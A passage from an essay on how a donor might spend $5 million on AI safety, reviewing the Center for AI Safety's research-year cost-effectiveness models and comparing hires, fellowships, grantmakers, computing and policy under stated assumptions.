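Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost around $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At $2.50, $5 million pays for two million hours, enough to run 228 chips for a year. That would cover more than 600 projects of the size Owen and Bye gave each AI model when they asked it to invent a training method, but only a small part of the computing needed to train a leading model. Governments and companies also give computing away. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for example, offered grants of up to £1 million along with cloud credits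 from Amazon. A donor adds very little by paying for computing that a group could have had free.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the most detailed comparison so far of ways to expand AI safety research. It measures research in *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with specially designed inputs). To value a programme, the center multiplies factors for each participant's type of job, ability, hours, relevance of topic, productivity and chance of staying in AI, and adds up the results over their whole career. It gives later years less weight and subtracts the research that would have happened without the programme.

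| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Five years of a talented PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
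| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the Center for AI Safety's models, taken at face value, a conference party is 170 times as cost-effective as a talented scientist. The Center presents the models as a starting point for discussion and doesn't conclude that donors should fund more parties. The reasons for the strange ranking are still informative.

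The main difference is the cost per person, about $15 for the social event and $500,000 for the scientist. The event reached about 350 people, and the model estimates that one evening led each of them to do an additional 0.43 years of high-quality safety research. This assumes that attendees shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. Nobody has measured this shift, and a small error in it changes the estimate enormously. There is also little room to spend more on such events, because $5 million would pay for 960 of them and there aren't 960 suitable conferences.

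The estimate of 84 research years from the scientist in a single year also looks generous. It is based on the scientist being ten times as able as the average researcher and moving from a topic with no safety value to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Those factors multiply to 100 research years before small deductions. If the scientist were only three times as able as average, which is roughly what the programming data suggest for a one-in-a-hundred programmer, the yield would be about 25 research years, or 50 per $1 million, which is lower than the student group's.

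Programmers rank low in the Center for AI Safety's model because it assumes that an engineer's hour is worth a tenth of a scientist's, and a professor's hour ten times a scientist's. Under that assumption, an engineer as gifted as the scientist in the table, at the same salary, would produce 17 research years per $1 million and rank below the summer course. The employers who told interviewers that they were short of great engineers would presumably value an engineer's hour much more highly. The model can't test whether they are right, because the value of an engineer's hour is one of its inputs.

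Timing matters almost as much. The Center for AI Safety treats research as 20 percent less valuable for each year it is delayed, partly because an extra researcher adds more to a new field of three people than to a field of 300. At that rate, one year of research now is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, because there will be better models to study, would value a year of research now at only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of training that student.

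The models also leave out the salaries that others will pay a student who joins the field, though they count the decades of research that the student will do. And they assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so spending on policy can't come out ahead.

### Five million dollars, six ways

A comparison for this decade should include policy and those missing costs. The comparison below covers about five years and measures everything in *researcher-years*. A researcher-year is the work an ordinary, properly supervised safety researcher does in a year. The prices are rounded guesses based on those above, and all the other inputs are assumptions too.

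- **Exceptional hire.** The hire costs $600,000 a year and one ordinary researcher in support costs $400,000. There is an even chance that the hire is worth five ordinary researchers and an even chance that they are worth one, so they average three. They would otherwise have done 60 percent as much safety work elsewhere, and the supporting researcher 30 percent.
- **Ordinary researchers.** Each costs $400,000 a year, including management and basic computing, and would otherwise have done 30 percent as much safety work.
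- **Fellowships.** The money pays for 100 places at $50,000. Four fellows fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, each for four years. Their employers would have spent the salaries on something half as useful. The research fellows do during the programme just makes up for the mentors' time.
- **Grantmakers.** Four people at $250,000 a year join a funder with money waiting. Each gets $10 million a year to projects one year sooner, which makes it worth 10 percent more. The projects would have done 30 percent of the extra work anyway, and each grantmaker would otherwise have done half a researcher-year of safety work a year.
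- **Computing.** An extra $50,000 a year for researchers who already have jobs covers 100 researcher-years and raises output by 15 percent. A third of the computing would have been available free.
- **Policy.** A campaign raises the chance of a three-month delay to dangerous systems by 3 percentage points. Other campaigners would have achieved a fifth of that.

The policy figure is based on a 3 percent chance of a three-month delay. If 1,000 people work on technical safety, the delay gives them 250 more researcher-years. But extra time is worth more than the same amount of work from extra people. If the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5, the delay is worth 250 / 0.5 = 500 researcher-years of additional hiring, and a 3 percent chance of it is worth 15 researcher-years.

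| Use of $5 million | Researcher-years gained | Would have happened anyway | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Policy that buys time | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Computing | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Exceptional hire with support | 20 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary researchers | 12.5 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Fellowships | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Only the grantmakers stand out, and the other five are too close to rank. The exceptional hire was well ahead of the ordinary researchers before the subtraction, but the two end up nearly level because exceptional people usually have other good offers, some of them in AI safety.

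Two other cases use different assumptions. In the first, the exceptional person would otherwise have gone to a hedge fund and done no safety work. In the second, the same is true and the funder also had no money waiting, so the grantmakers speed nothing up and only give up their own safety work.

| Use of $5 million | Original | Hire would have left safety | No money waiting either |
|---|---|---|---|
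| Exceptional hire with support | 9.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Policy that buys time | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary researchers | 8.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Fellowships | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Grantmakers | 25 | 25 | −10 |

The first change moves the exceptional hire from fourth place to second. The second change moves them to first and the grantmakers to last. What the hire would otherwise do matters more than whether they are exceptional. If the employer were certain that the hire was worth five ordinary researchers, but they would have done 60 percent as much elsewhere, the net figure would be only 13.5.

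Grantmakers come out ahead in this comparison, but a donor may also find it hard to fund more of them. Coefficient Giving has money waiting to be granted and can already pay more salaries, but it is short of suitable candidates, so a $5 million gift wouldn't help it hire. The donor would have to find a funder with unspent money and good candidates but no budget to hire them, which is rather unusual.

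The policy estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed 3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a three-month delay, and nobody knows the real figure. Each point is worth four researcher-years after the subtraction, so a campaign has to raise that chance by about 2.4 points to match the exceptional hire in the original table. Policy comes last if the increase is only one point and first by a wide margin if it is ten. The figure could be negative if a campaign produces a badly written law, or delays careful developers while careless ones carry on. A longer delay would be worth proportionally more, and a lower λ would raise the value of each month of delay.

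The gain from spending on computing is almost as uncertain. The average is 15 percent, but some groups might nearly double their output and others would gain nothing, so a donor can do much better than average by asking how long each group's experiments wait for a free chip.

The elasticity of supply gives a rough check on the hiring figures. If other employers have fixed salary budgets, hiring one person adds e / (1 + e) of a person to the field, where e is the elasticity, and other employers can afford correspondingly fewer people. Assuming that 70 percent of an ordinary researcher's work is additional therefore implies an elasticity of 2.3. That is far above the 0.14 for inventors, though not absurd for a field with so many trained applicants. The 40 percent assumed for the exceptional hire implies 0.67, which may be optimistic for people with such rare skills. With an elasticity of 0.14,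 $5 million would add only 2.5 researcher-years if spent on the exceptional hire and 1.5 if spent on ordinary ones, and spending it on computing or policy would be better than either.
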